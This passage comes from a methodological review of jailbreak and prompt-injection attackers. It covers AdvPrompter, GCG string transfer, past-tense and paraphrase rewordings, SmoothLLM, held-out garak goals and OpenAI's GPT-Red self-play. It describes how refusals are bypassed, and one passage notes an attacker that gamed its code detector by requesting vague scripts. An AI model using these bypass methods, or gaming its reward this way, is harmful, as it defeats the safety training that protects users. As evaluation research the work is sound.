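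The columns for training requests also allow a rough estimate of memorisation. On Vicuna-7B, the generator's success rate with one try fell by 23 points from training to test requests, and the fixed string's fell by 18. The generator's drop alone is therefore not good evidence of heavy memorisation. A fixed string can be overfitted to the training requests too, and the test requests may have been harder. Averaged over the six targets, the generator fell about six points further than the fixed string. This gap is small, and it is imprecise because several scores are close to 0% or 100% and had little room to change.

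The single-try ranking is also fragile. With one try on Mistral, AdvPrompter leads the fixed GCG string by 54.3% to 46.2% when the judge checks for refusal phrases, but trails it by 35.1% to 41.4% under the stricter StrongREJECT judge. *AdvPrompter* reports that the order of the methods stayed the same under StrongREJECT, which is true with ten tries but not in this single-try comparison. In some of the generator's apparent successes, its added text had made the request harmless. One addition turned a request for help with cyberbullying into a request for phrases to watch out for, and the target answered that instead.

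The trained generator's best result was on Llama 2, the hardest target. A version that first learned from attacks on Vicuna-13B reached 46.1% on the test requests with ten tries, while the fixed strings reached 2.1%. But that baseline is suspiciously weak, since Liao and Sun got 39% from a single fixed string using the same kind of attack on the same target. The two studies differed in how long they searched and how they judged success, and either difference could matter. A generator's lead over a fixed attack means little unless the researchers have put real effort into the fixed attack.

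### Investigator agents

In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write prompts that would produce a given reply. In the first stage, it learned from 110,163 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, paired with replies from the target model, Llama-3.1 8B. In the second stage, it wrote several prompts for each harmful reply, and the training favoured those that made the target more likely to give that reply. The trained attacker then wrote 25 candidate prompts for each of 50 AdvBench requests. It succeeded on all 50 requests, compared with 42% after the first stage alone.

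Li and colleagues generated the 5,000 second-stage training examples by showing a language model three items at a time from the test set and asking it to write more like them. Some of these examples could therefore be close rewordings of test requests. The attacker's success rate rose from 42% to 100% in the stage that used them. The gain may be largely real, since other attackers do nearly as well on AdvBench, but the experiment cannot show that the attacker handles requests unlike those in its training. Even if the training data had been independent of the test set, 50 successes out of 50 would give a 95% interval of 93% to 100%.

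Li and colleagues did check whether the attacker had simply learned to repeat jailbreaks written by people, which might have been among the chatbot prompts in the first stage. They repeated the training with a fully synthetic set of prompts in that stage, and the attacker again succeeded on all 50. The result therefore did not require human-written jailbreaks in the first stage, but the second stage still overlapped with the test.

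### Why one string works on many requests

The performance of fixed strings in these studies is not specific to AdvBench. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) used GCG to find strings on 25 requests, then added each string, unchanged, to requests from five other sets: 25 unseen requests from AdvBench, the 100 in MaliciousInstruct, and three sets of 40, 100 and 178 requests on subjects such as vaccination and hate speech. They measured how much each string raised the share of harmful replies compared with the same requests without it, so every figure includes one of the four controls.

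Meade and colleagues looked most closely at four models whose developers had taught them to refuse by fine-tuning on example replies, not on preferences between replies. On all four, the strings worked better on the unseen AdvBench requests than on the 25 requests used to generate them. They worked almost as well on three of the other sets, and had a smaller but still noticeable effect on the fourth. Meade and colleagues note that the requests were all of similar length and often similar in style, so longer ones might be harder to jailbreak. Their judge also checked only whether a reply was harmful, so a harmful reply on the wrong subject counted as a success.

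A fixed attack can pass a held-out test even on new subjects, but it has to suit the target model. When Meade and colleagues moved attack strings between 13 models, they often stopped working. On the six models with preference training, strings from other models barely raised the rate of harmful replies. Strings did not even transfer between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

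Results also varied between searches. Meade and colleagues optimised three strings on both Llama 2 models together, and two of the strings produced no harmful replies from either model. This variation may partly explain why the fixed baselines in the AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter studies differ so widely on Llama 2. It is also a good reason to run several searches before calling a fixed attack weak.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked inside the target to find out what makes a string work on a request it was not made for. They used an earlier discovery called the refusal direction. As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers take the average activations for harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones. The result,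 v, is a direction that is closely tied to refusal: adding it makes the model refuse harmless prompts, and removing it makes the model less likely to refuse harmful ones. If a(r) stands for the activations on request r alone and a(r + s) for those after adding string s, the string's push away from refusal is

push = a(r) · v − a(r + s) · v

where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

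Ball and colleagues made jailbreak strings for each of 100 requests and also tested them on the other requests. For the two smaller models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B, they made 100 strings per request, or 10,000 per model. Some strings worked on many requests, and for some requests many different strings worked. A string could fail on the request it was made for and still work on others.

A larger push went with a higher chance of success on three of the four models. On Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3.4. On Vicuna, the link appeared only after the researchers controlled for other factors. Similarity in meaning between the original and new requests had a small effect on every model. To test whether the push causes success, the researchers changed the search to favour strings with a larger push. On Llama 3.2, the share of request-string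 pairs that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings. This supports a causal role, though choosing the best of six settings makes the effect look larger. The measured factors left most of the variation in success unexplained.

These findings suggest that a fixed string works across requests because it interferes with a process the target uses to refuse many of them. A high ASR on unseen requests may therefore reflect how the target refuses more than what the attacker has learned.

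### Near-copies on both sides of a split

All the AdvBench results above have a further weakness, because the list is repetitive. Souly and colleagues counted 24 bomb-making requests, and Meade and colleagues note that 25 of the 520 requests contain the word "bomb". Meade and colleagues credit earlier papers with raising the concern, including *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced an attack called PAIR. They used a shorter, hand-picked version of AdvBench in their own experiments.

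If a random split puts a fraction f of the list into training, a test request with m near-copies elsewhere on the list has a chance of about

1 − (1 − f)^m

of having at least one of them in the training set. With AdvPrompter's 60% for training, the chance is 60% for a request with one near-copy, 94% for a request with three and practically 100% for a bomb-making request with 23. A check for exact repeats, such as Liao and Sun made, catches none of these. Their 56 hard requests are open to the same doubt. GCG can succeed on one wording and fail on another, so a hard test request may have an easy near-copy among the 318 training requests.

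Near-copies inflate the results little for a fixed string, which treats every request alike, but they can inflate them a lot for an attacker that takes the request as input, because it can reuse an attack it learned for a similar request. They therefore exaggerate the advantage that studies cite as evidence of adaptation. They also hide memorisation. AdvPrompter's extra fall of about six points between training and test requests might have been larger on a list without near-copies. Ball and colleagues found that meaning had a weak effect, but this does not settle the question because they studied fixed strings on a list chosen for its diversity.

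That list comes from *JailbreakBench* (2024), one of several attempts to build a less repetitive test set. It has 100 requests in ten categories: 18 from AdvBench, 27 from the earlier collections behind the HarmBench benchmark, and 55 new ones. Another approach is to prune AdvBench itself. *HarmLevelBench* (2024) notes that the PAIR researchers' pruned version has close to one query per topic, and counts this as a limitation because it makes categories hard to study. This lack of repetition is mostly an advantage for testing generalisation, but pruning leaves few requests. With 50 test requests and a true success rate near 50%, the 95% interval is about 27 percentage points wide.

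### Splitting by meaning

Researchers can keep a longer list if they split it by groups of similar requests rather than individually. They compare every pair, link those that are too similar, merge linked pairs into groups and assign each whole group to either training or testing. If request A resembles B and B resembles C, all three must go to the same side, even if A and C have little in common. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) merges near-duplicate images the same way and counts a test image as leaked if its group also contains a training image. The same count would work for AdvBench, and would let researchers re-score old experiments on the test requests that haven't leaked, without retraining.

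Deciding which requests count as similar is the difficult step. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a study of tools that detect harmful requests, draws on AdvBench, JailbreakBench and several other lists. It groups requests as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity (the number of elements two texts share divided by the number that occur in either) is at least 0.8. It also keeps every rewritten request with its original, and its software checks that no group appears in both the training and test data. If the elements are single words, "What tools do I need to cut down a stop sign?" and the same question about a street sign share 10 of 12 words and score 0.83, so they would go into the same group. "Which equipment would remove a stop sign?" shares only three of 15 words with the first question and scores 0.20, although it asks for nearly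 the same thing.

Word overlap thus misses paraphrases, but researchers can still group them if they know which request each one came from, as they do when they write the variants themselves. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), which tests AI tutors, builds its questions in families around a shared idea and assigns 108 whole families to development and 252 to testing. For an existing list such as AdvBench, researchers could compare sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a sentence's meaning. Ball and colleagues used these to measure the similarity of requests, though not to split them. Researchers would still have to choose how similar two requests must be to go in the same group. If the threshold is too high, paraphrases of training requests end up in the test set, and if it is too low, chains of vaguely related requests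 merge into a few huge groups. Reporting results at several thresholds would be sensible. If an attacker's ASR falls steadily as the threshold is lowered, near-copies were helping it.

As of late 2026, splits of this kind are easier to find in work on defences and in other fields than in work on attackers. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an attacker that stores its experience in a memory. Its researchers shuffled AdvBench once, set aside the first 100 requests to start the memory, and tested on three sets of 50 taken from the next 300. They used the same test requests in the same order for every method on a given target, which makes the comparisons fair. But the split is random, so if a test request has three near-copies in AdvBench, there is about a 47% chance that at least one was among the first 100. An attacker with a memory is also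 the kind most likely to benefit from this overlap, because it can look up what worked on a similar request. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning, also takes its harmful requests from a split of AdvBench, and would have the same problem unless that split keeps near-copies together.

Other recent tests separate training from test cases by difficulty. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), an attacker trained by reinforcement learning tries to misuse an AI agent that has access to tools. It succeeded on 67.0% of very difficult tasks kept out of training, compared with 1.7% for the baseline. This gain is far too large to be explained by judge error or chance. However, the learned attacks tended to converge on short patterns that read like instructions, so the attacker may have found a few texts that work on this target almost regardless of the task. Harder tasks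 are also not necessarily different in kind from easier ones. Padmakumar and colleagues avoid near-copies more thoroughly by keeping whole adversarial goals, with all their requests, out of training.

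## Tests with paraphrased requests and paraphrased attacks

Keeping near-copies of training requests out of the test set doesn't change the style of the requests, so an attacker trained and tested on AdvBench is still given only commands. Experimenters can vary the form by rewording either the original request, before giving it to the attacker, or the finished attack prompt. Most published results come from rewording finished attacks, because researchers first used paraphrasing as a defence.

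### Rewording finished attacks

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, placed a paraphrasing model between the user and the target model, hoping it would keep the meaning of ordinary instructions but fail to reproduce adversarial strings. They used GCG to make 20-token strings and had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each attack prompt. They also sent the plain requests.

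| Target | Attack | Attack, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing removed the attack's effect on all three models. Alpaca still complied after paraphrasing, but the last column shows that it answered nearly everything even without the attack. The strings rarely got past the paraphrasing model, which in most cases left them out and reworded only the request. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a reworded string would still work, and a near-random string has no meaning for a paraphrase to preserve.

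Paraphrasing harmless instructions lowered the quality of the replies by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco. The paraphrasing defence was also not secure against an attacker who knew the paraphrasing model's weights. In a trial with Llama 2 as the paraphraser, Jain and colleagues found an input that made it return a chosen adversarial string exactly.

Readable attacks can be paraphrased, and some still work afterwards. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Model Transfer to All*, found that attacks selected for robustness to small changes also succeed more often against paraphrasing and other defences.

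### Random changes to characters

Small random changes are a better test for near-random strings. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) randomly replaced 10% of the characters in GCG's strings. The ASR fell from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. Most of each string was unchanged, so these attacks depended on exact characters.

The defence that Robey and colleagues built on this finding makes several copies of the whole prompt, changes random characters in each, and sends them all to the target. A judge checks the replies, and the system returns one that agrees with the majority verdict. If each changed copy defeats the attack with probability α, independently of the others, the defence succeeds with N copies with probability

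Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, this is 99.4%. The defended ASR would be 0.6%, although the attack still works on one changed copy in five. A vote is useful in a defence, but it makes attacks look more fragile than they are. To measure fragility, an experimenter needs the success rate per copy.

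On Vicuna and GPT-4, the full defence only halved the ASR of PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps refining a readable prompt. This suggests that many of PAIR's prompts still work after small spelling changes. On GPT-3.5, however, the defence cut PAIR's ASR by a factor of 29, so readable text evidently gives an attack only partial protection. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2025), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, also found PAIR fragile on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where a defence that replaced words with synonyms cut PAIR's ASR from 71% to 21% and GCG's from 47% to 15%.

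Random changes also make models less accurate on harmless prompts. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters changed in each copy, Llama 2's accuracy on questions about everyday physical tasks fell from 76.7% to 70.3%, and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Robey and colleagues avoided much of this loss by having the model answer the original prompt whenever the vote indicated no jailbreak.

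### Rewording requests with no attacker

Rewording can also make a target answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, wrote 440 unsafe requests as commands and made 20 variants of each. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and compared the share of variants answered with the share of original commands answered.

| Variant | Change across the eight models, in points |
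|---|---|
| Question | −13 to +2 |
| Slang | −11 to +12 |
| Misspellings | −2 to +12 |
| Technical terms | +8 to +19 |
| Languages with little training data | −58 to +60 |
| Added persuasion | 0 to +67 |
| Encoded text | −68 to +16 |

Only the first four variants are close to ordinary paraphrases, and of these only technical terms raised the rate on every model. The persuasion variants add an argument that the original request did not contain, so they are already a kind of attack. The large falls for encoded text come mostly from models that could not read it and replied with nonsense, which Xie and colleagues counted as refusal.

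A change of tense had a much larger effect. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2025), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn the 100 JailbreakBench requests into questions about the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests. It answered 57% of the past-tense versions with one attempt per request, and 88% with 20 attempts, each using a new rewording. The 57% is the fairer comparison with the 1%. The 88% came from a GPT-4 judge, and two other judges put it at 65% and 73%. With 20 attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53% and Llama 3 8B from 0% to 27%.

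These results are for 2024 models, but the follow-up experiments help explain them. Future-tense questions worked less well than past-tense ones, succeeding 61% of the time on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 20 attempts, so rewording alone was not enough. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on the other 50. When those examples made up 5% of the training data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to zero. The rewording method had not changed, so its earlier success must have depended on a gap in the target's training. The added training also raised refusals of harmless requests on similar subjects from 3% to 22%. When the examples made up only 2% of the data, the model refused 6% of these harmless requests, but the attack still worked 24% of the time.

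Addepalli and colleagues asked GPT-4o for about 1,000 paraphrases of each JailbreakBench request, without telling it to get around a refusal. When GPT-4o was also the target, it answered none of the original requests on the first try, and only 3% of them when each was repeated unchanged 100 times. At least one paraphrase worked for 67% of the requests. However, an average of only 22 in 1,000 paraphrases worked, and only 6% of the requests had 100 or more successful paraphrases.

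The same study tested natural questions that were related to the original request and often contained details from a possible answer. At least one of these questions worked for 89% of the requests on GPT-4o. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate fell only from 95% to 84% under synonym replacement, but each request had about 123 successful questions, and the attack needed only one of them to survive. If each question had an independent 2% chance of surviving, about 92% of requests would still have a working question. The comparison with PAIR is therefore weak evidence of how robust each individual prompt is.

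### Why a change of form can defeat refusal

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, rewrote the JailbreakBench requests in seven other grammatical forms and tested them on 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. With ten tries per request, the conditional form raised the ASR most for all 16 models, by 15 to 71 points over the original commands. Because the same form was the most effective for every model, it is less likely that picking the best of seven exaggerated the effect.

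The models' internal activations still seemed to encode whether a request was harmful. A simple classifier reading them separated harmful from harmless requests with about 70% accuracy in every form. In a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, Klerings and colleagues found an internal feature linked to commands. Strengthening it made the model refuse every harmful request it had answered in another form, while strengthening random features did so only 18% of the time. Refusal in that model therefore depended partly on whether the request looked like a command.

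This probably comes from training data dominated by commands. Adding more varied sentence forms to the training data cut the ASR for the worst form from 85% to 8%. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) provides similar evidence on a smaller scale. In 13 selected cases, a model refused a statement but not another wording of the same proposition. Restoring the internal difference between the two wordings brought back the refusal in 12 of them. Wording can also cause mistakes on harmless requests, and Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, describe models that refuse one version of a harmless prompt and answer another.

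### Newer models

Models released since 2024 still have this weakness, though few studies test the same rewordings on old and new models. *PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from 2026, on 403 of the SORRY-Bench requests. The model answered 17.1% of the plain requests and an average of 25.4% across 19 variants. Adding persuasion was the most effective change, so rewording alone probably has a smaller effect than this eight-point rise. A version the researchers trained to give supportive refusals answered almost none of the requests in any variant. But this consistency did not carry over to another test, where the trained version refused only 17% of unsafe requests, compared with 59% for the original model.

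In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) repeated the past-tense test on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, with one attempt per request. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 57%, with 61% on GPT-4o and 45% on GPT-5. It was just over 60% on the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, where none of seven more elaborate attacks got above 8%. These rates may be too high, because the judge was given only the reply and counted it as a success if it contained any information that someone could plausibly misuse. The comparison also has no results for plain requests, so it is impossible to tell how much the past tense raised the ASR.

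Published paraphrase tests of the leading closed models of late 2026 are hard to find. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) covers only plain requests. Six recent models wrote refusals to between 70% and 96% of 97 harmful JailbreakBench requests. The paper also distinguishes a model's own refusals from those of the provider's input filter. On one set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, the filter accounted for about three quarters of Claude Opus 5's refusals. This matters for paraphrase tests because a filter can also be sensitive to wording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the filters on OpenAI's o1 models blocked 78% of present-tense requests but only 27% of past-tense ones.

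### Rewording requests before a trained attacker sees them

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have reworded a trained attacker's held-out requests and compared the attacker's success on both versions. The AmpleGCG test on MaliciousInstruct came close because it moved from commands to questions, but the content of the requests changed too. Li, Liu and colleagues trained a generator and tested it on 196 held-out requests in their original wording.

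A good result on reworded requests would be hard to interpret without a control that uses the same requests without the attack. Suppose an attacker succeeded on 60% of past-tense requests against GPT-4o with one attempt each. The past-tense requests alone succeeded 57% of the time, so the attacker would have added about three points.

The original wording of a held-out request is as new to the attacker as a paraphrase of it, so a drop in ASR between the two shows that the attacker or the target is sensitive to wording, but not that the attacker memorised anything. To test for memorised wording, the experimenter also needs to paraphrase the training requests. Suppose the ASR is 80% on training requests in their exact wording, 50% on paraphrases of them and 50% on held-out requests. If the target treats all three sets alike when they are sent without an attack, the extra 30 points probably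 come from the exact wording. If the ASR on the paraphrases were also 80%, the attacker would have learned something about those particular requests that doesn't depend on their exact wording.

### Correcting for the target's sensitivity to wording

The plain-request control needs to cover both wordings. The following numbers are invented.

| What the target receives | Original wording | Reworded |
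|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5% | 15% |
| Attack prompt | 60% | 35% |
| Attack's added effect | 55 points | 20 points |

When the request is reworded, the attack's added effect (its ASR minus the success rate without the attack) falls from 55 points to 20, so the attack keeps only about a third of what it contributed. Its ASR falls by only 25 points and stays above half its original value, because the reworded request works more often without any attack. A reader who looked only at ASR would mistake the target's weakness to the reworded request for robustness in the attack.

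The results of Li, Liu and colleagues allow the same calculation with real data, since they applied the paraphrase defence to plain requests as well as to attacks from AmpleGCG. A GPT-4 judge gave these rates:

| Target | Plain request, original → paraphrased | AmpleGCG, original → paraphrased | Added effect, original → paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.5% → 8.7% | 90.8% → 15.3% | 90.3 → 6.6 points |
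| Guanaco-7B | 20.4% → 27.6% | 90.8% → 31.6% | 70.4 → 4.1 points |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.5% → 0.5% | 71.9% → 2.6% | 71.4 → 2.0 points |

On Guanaco, the paraphrased requests alone account for 27.6 points of the paraphrased attack's 31.6% success rate, which leaves 4 points for the attack itself. Its effect may be even smaller, because the generator probably had more attempts than the plain requests.

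Changing how the target splits text into tokens can have a similar effect without changing the words. Jain and colleagues broke some tokens into smaller pieces, which lowered GCG's ASR on Vicuna from 79% to 52% but raised the rate for plain requests from 6% to 11%. The attack's advantage over plain requests therefore fell from 73 to 41 percentage points. On Falcon-7B, the attack had no advantage even without this change, succeeding on 70% of requests compared with 78% for plain requests.

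Subtraction becomes misleading when the plain request often succeeds, because the attack can then add little. One alternative is to divide the added effect by the share of requests that the target refuses without an attack. In the invented example, this gives 55/95, or 58%, for the original wording and 20/85, or 24%, for the reworded version.

Both calculations use averages, and an attack may cause some requests to fail that would have worked without it. If reworded requests succeed 35% of the time with the attack and 15% without it, the share that succeed only with the attack could be anywhere from 20% to 35%. Recording all four results for each request gives the exact share and helps reduce the uncertainty, which is large when four rates each have their own error. With 100 requests, and treating the four rates as independent, the 95% interval for the 35-point fall runs from about 19 to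 51 points.

### Checking that the meaning survived

The correction assumes that the reworded request still asks for the same thing. Measuring word overlap misses real paraphrases, and it can also miss a change of meaning. For example, "What tools do I need to put up a stop sign?" and the question about cutting one down share nine of their 13 distinct words.

Sentence embeddings handle synonyms better. Li, Liu and colleagues used them to measure similarity, as did Addepalli and colleagues. But two sentences about the same subject can have similar embeddings and opposite aims. Addepalli and colleagues warn that an attacker could also create prompts that score as similar while meaning something different. Embeddings are useful for discarding paraphrases that differ greatly from the original, but a person or a capable model should check the rest.

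The checker can ask whether a full answer to the reworded request would also answer the original. For example, a past-tense question about how people used to cut down stop signs can get either instructions or a history of vandalism. If the judge were given only the reworded question, a harmless history could count as a complete answer. Andriushchenko and Flammarion handled this by having the judge compare each reply with the original request. Even so, they found that some of the o1 models' replies counted as successes while giving only general information.

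The checker should not know whether the attack worked, since knowing could tempt them to reject paraphrases where it failed and keep those where it succeeded. If a paraphrase fails the check, the experimenter should remove that request from all four cells of the comparison. Checking every paraphrase is better than checking a sample, as Klerings and colleagues did for each grammatical form, because a few requests can account for most of the successes.

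A target may also fail to understand a rewording that a person finds clear. To test for this, the experimenter can make the same kind of change to harmless requests and check whether the target still answers them properly. If it cannot understand those, its failure to answer harmful ones is not refusal. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) notes that character-level changes can leave a model unable to understand ordinary prompts, and recommends changes that preserve meaning instead.

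### How strongly to reword

It is best to test paraphrases of several strengths, because a very light rewording leaves a near-copy on which even an attacker that depends on memorised text may succeed, while a very heavy one can lose details that the request or the attack needs. For example, one version could only replace words with synonyms, another could also change the sentence structure, and a third could be written from scratch by someone who has seen only a description of the request. An attack depends on particular words if its added effect disappears when only synonyms change. If the effect disappears only in the version written from scratch, the new text may have dropped the strategy itself.

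In Addepalli and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ASR of natural related questions depended on how similar the questions had to be to the original. It was nearly 80% when the minimum embedding similarity was 0.7, and it fell as they raised that threshold. A study that reported only the lowest threshold would therefore give a higher ASR for what looked like the same test.

Stronger changes do not always lower the measured ASR. When Robey and colleagues changed 20% of the characters and used few copies, the ASR was sometimes higher than with smaller changes. The target often replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and some judges count this reply as a jailbreak. Reading a sample of replies at each strength would catch this error.

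The experimenter should generate several rewordings at each strength and report their average success rate. A best-of-20 rate measures how often at least one of 20 rewordings succeeds, which can be much higher: for GPT-4o, it was 88%, compared with 57% for a single rewording. Extra rewordings do not add new strategies, although they can raise a diversity score based on wording.

### When the paraphrasing model refuses or cleans up the text

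Many paraphrasing models have safety training. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes returned a refusal instead of a paraphrase, which is why Alpaca's ASR fell to 88%, below the 95% for plain requests. When given harmless instructions, the paraphrasing model occasionally answered them instead of paraphrasing them, and its answer went to the target model as if it were the instruction. Vicuna would then thank the user for the information.

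Suppose the paraphraser refuses 20 of 100 attack prompts and the target answers 28 of the other 80. The ASR against the whole defence is 28%, because a user gets nothing useful from the 20 refusals. The rate among the 80 reworded prompts, 35%, is a better measure of whether the attack survives rewording. The 20 refused prompts probably contain the most obviously harmful requests, so the experimenter should calculate the other three rates on the same 80 requests.

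Telling the paraphraser not to refuse may help. *NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) tells its paraphraser to rewrite the text even if it is harmful and to output only the rewritten version. The paraphraser may still replace an incriminating word with a neutral one, turn a request for instructions into a general question, or leave out the part of the prompt that made the attack work. A softened request can raise the plain-request rate and a missing strategy can lower the attack's rate, so the two errors together can make an attack look far more fragile than it is.

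Length limits can do similar damage. Jain and colleagues limited paraphrases to 100 tokens, which is enough for a one-sentence request and a short string. An attack prompt of several paragraphs would be summarised or cut off partway. The experimenter can raise the limit, or paraphrase one paragraph at a time and check that each keeps its function.

Experimenters can find these problems by saving every paraphrase, labelling each one as faithful, refused, answered, softened, shortened or missing the attack, and reporting the number in each group. Repeating the test with a second paraphrasing model, or with people rewording a small sample by hand, would show whether the result depends on the paraphraser.

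## New goals, environments and targets

A reworded request keeps the same goal and setting. A developer who uses an attacker on a new product also needs it to handle kinds of misbehaviour, tools and models that it wasn't trained on. Two studies from 2026 test this. Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA held back whole adversarial goals from training. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried GPT-Red, their trained attacker, in new scenarios and on new targets.

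### Training on insults, testing on code

Padmakumar and colleagues took their goals from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses. They trained a Qwen3-8B attacker on 15 goals, most of which involve offensive text such as insults, threats and slurs. The six held-out goals involve code, such as getting the target to write malware, output raw control codes that can disrupt a user's terminal, or import software packages that do not exist.

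A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, prepared the material for every goal, including the held-out ones. From a one-line description, it wrote specific examples of the goal and a list of ways to disguise a request. In each input, the attacker received the goal, one example and one disguise, which it had to turn into an attack prompt. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attacker | Familiar goals | New goals |
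|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 33.89% | 20.87% |
| Trained version with the best validation score | 85% | 29.35% |
| Best version trained against Qwen3-8B as the target | not given | 37.8% |

The first row is the untrained-attacker control, which is demanding because the untrained model received the same detailed inputs. Training therefore helped on new goals, by 8.5 points for the version that Padmakumar and colleagues selected on validation, which scored 29.35%. The 37.8% is less representative, because a developer who also chose between versions by their success on familiar goals would have learned only from the final test that this version was better.

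Since every input named a disguise, the experiment measures how well the attacker applies a given strategy to a new goal. It does not test whether the attacker can choose a suitable strategy or find its own. The test on familiar goals is even easier. Padmakumar and colleagues split one pool of inputs into 36,220 for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Unless they kept examples and disguises apart, nearly every example and disguise in the test set also appeared in training, in a different combination.

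### Why the two gains are not comparable

Training added 51 points on familiar goals and 8.5 on new ones, but the two figures come from different judges. For each familiar goal, the large model wrote five yes-or-no questions about the target's reply. A judge model used these questions to set the reward during training, and a larger judge used them again in the test. Some of the 85% may therefore be replies that satisfied the questions without achieving the goal.

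garak's own detectors scored the attacks on new goals, mostly by searching replies for fixed patterns. They miss some real successes and count some failures as successes. The malware detector, for example, only checks whether the reply contains code. It missed code in PowerShell and some in Python, and it counted replies as successes when the target refused the exact request but supplied something related. If a detector missed half of all real successes and never raised a false alarm, a real gain of 17 points would appear as 8.5.

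One advantage of changing the judge is that the gain on new goals cannot come from exploiting the judge used in training. This kind of exploitation happened in earlier experiments, where Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers on one goal at a time, with a garak detector supplying the reward. The malware attacker learned to ask for a vague script for security purposes, because any code in the reply earned the reward. They did not find this behaviour when they sampled attacks from the version trained on many goals. Scoring both sets of replies with both judges would make the two gains comparable.

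The goals also differ in kind. Importing a nonexistent package is a mistake that models make even when answering innocent coding questions, so skill at disguising forbidden requests may add little. Without a control that uses plain requests, it is unclear how much of the 29.35% is due to the attacker.

The 29,400 test inputs for new goals make the sampling error very small, but they cover only six goals, and three of these are the same mistake in Python, Ruby and Rust. The small sampling error therefore greatly understates the uncertainty about new goals in general.

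### Zero scores and early peaks

On some new goals, both the trained and the untrained attacker scored zero. Padmakumar and colleagues found that the large model had changed these goals while writing its examples, so the attacker pursued one goal while the detector checked for another. One of the goals was to leak personal data through the address of an image. The detector checked only for images, but the inputs did not make clear that the target had to produce one, so an attack could achieve everything described in its input and still count as a failure.

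Such zeros come from a fault in the test and shrink the measured gain. If two of the six goals were stuck at zero, for example, the average gain would be 12.7 points on the other four, compared with 8.5 across all six.

The second oddity is that success on some new goals peaked earlier in training than success on familiar goals, which was highest after three passes through the training inputs. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have been overfitting to its training goals after the first pass. That would make sense if it was learning habits that help to elicit insults but not code. However, the evidence comes from versions of a single model, and success on one goal can also vary by chance from one version to the next. Repeating the training several times would show whether overfitting or chance explains the earlier peaks.

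The validation set contained only familiar goals, so it favoured the longer training and could not have revealed the problem. A developer who wants an attacker for new goals should hold out some goals for validation and others for the final test.

Training also made the successful attacks slightly more alike, as measured by their sentence embeddings. Padmakumar and colleagues tried adding a reward for differing from the untrained model's attacks. One configuration raised both variety and success on new goals, but slightly lowered success on familiar ones. With another, training collapsed and the attacker failed almost everywhere.

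### How GPT-Red learned

OpenAI trained GPT-Red mainly to write prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, then the company's best model, and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Their method is self-play, in which the attacker and its opponents train at the same time. One round works as follows:

1. The training system picks a task, such as searching a company's files, and a defender to carry it out. It also picks a place for the attack, usually the output of one tool, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as leaking a key.
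2. GPT-Red tries out drafts on the defender, reads what the defender does and revises them.
3. GPT-Red submits a final attack. Automatic checks give it no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for instance by editing something that a real outsider could not reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the final attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task. The training algorithm then updates both models.

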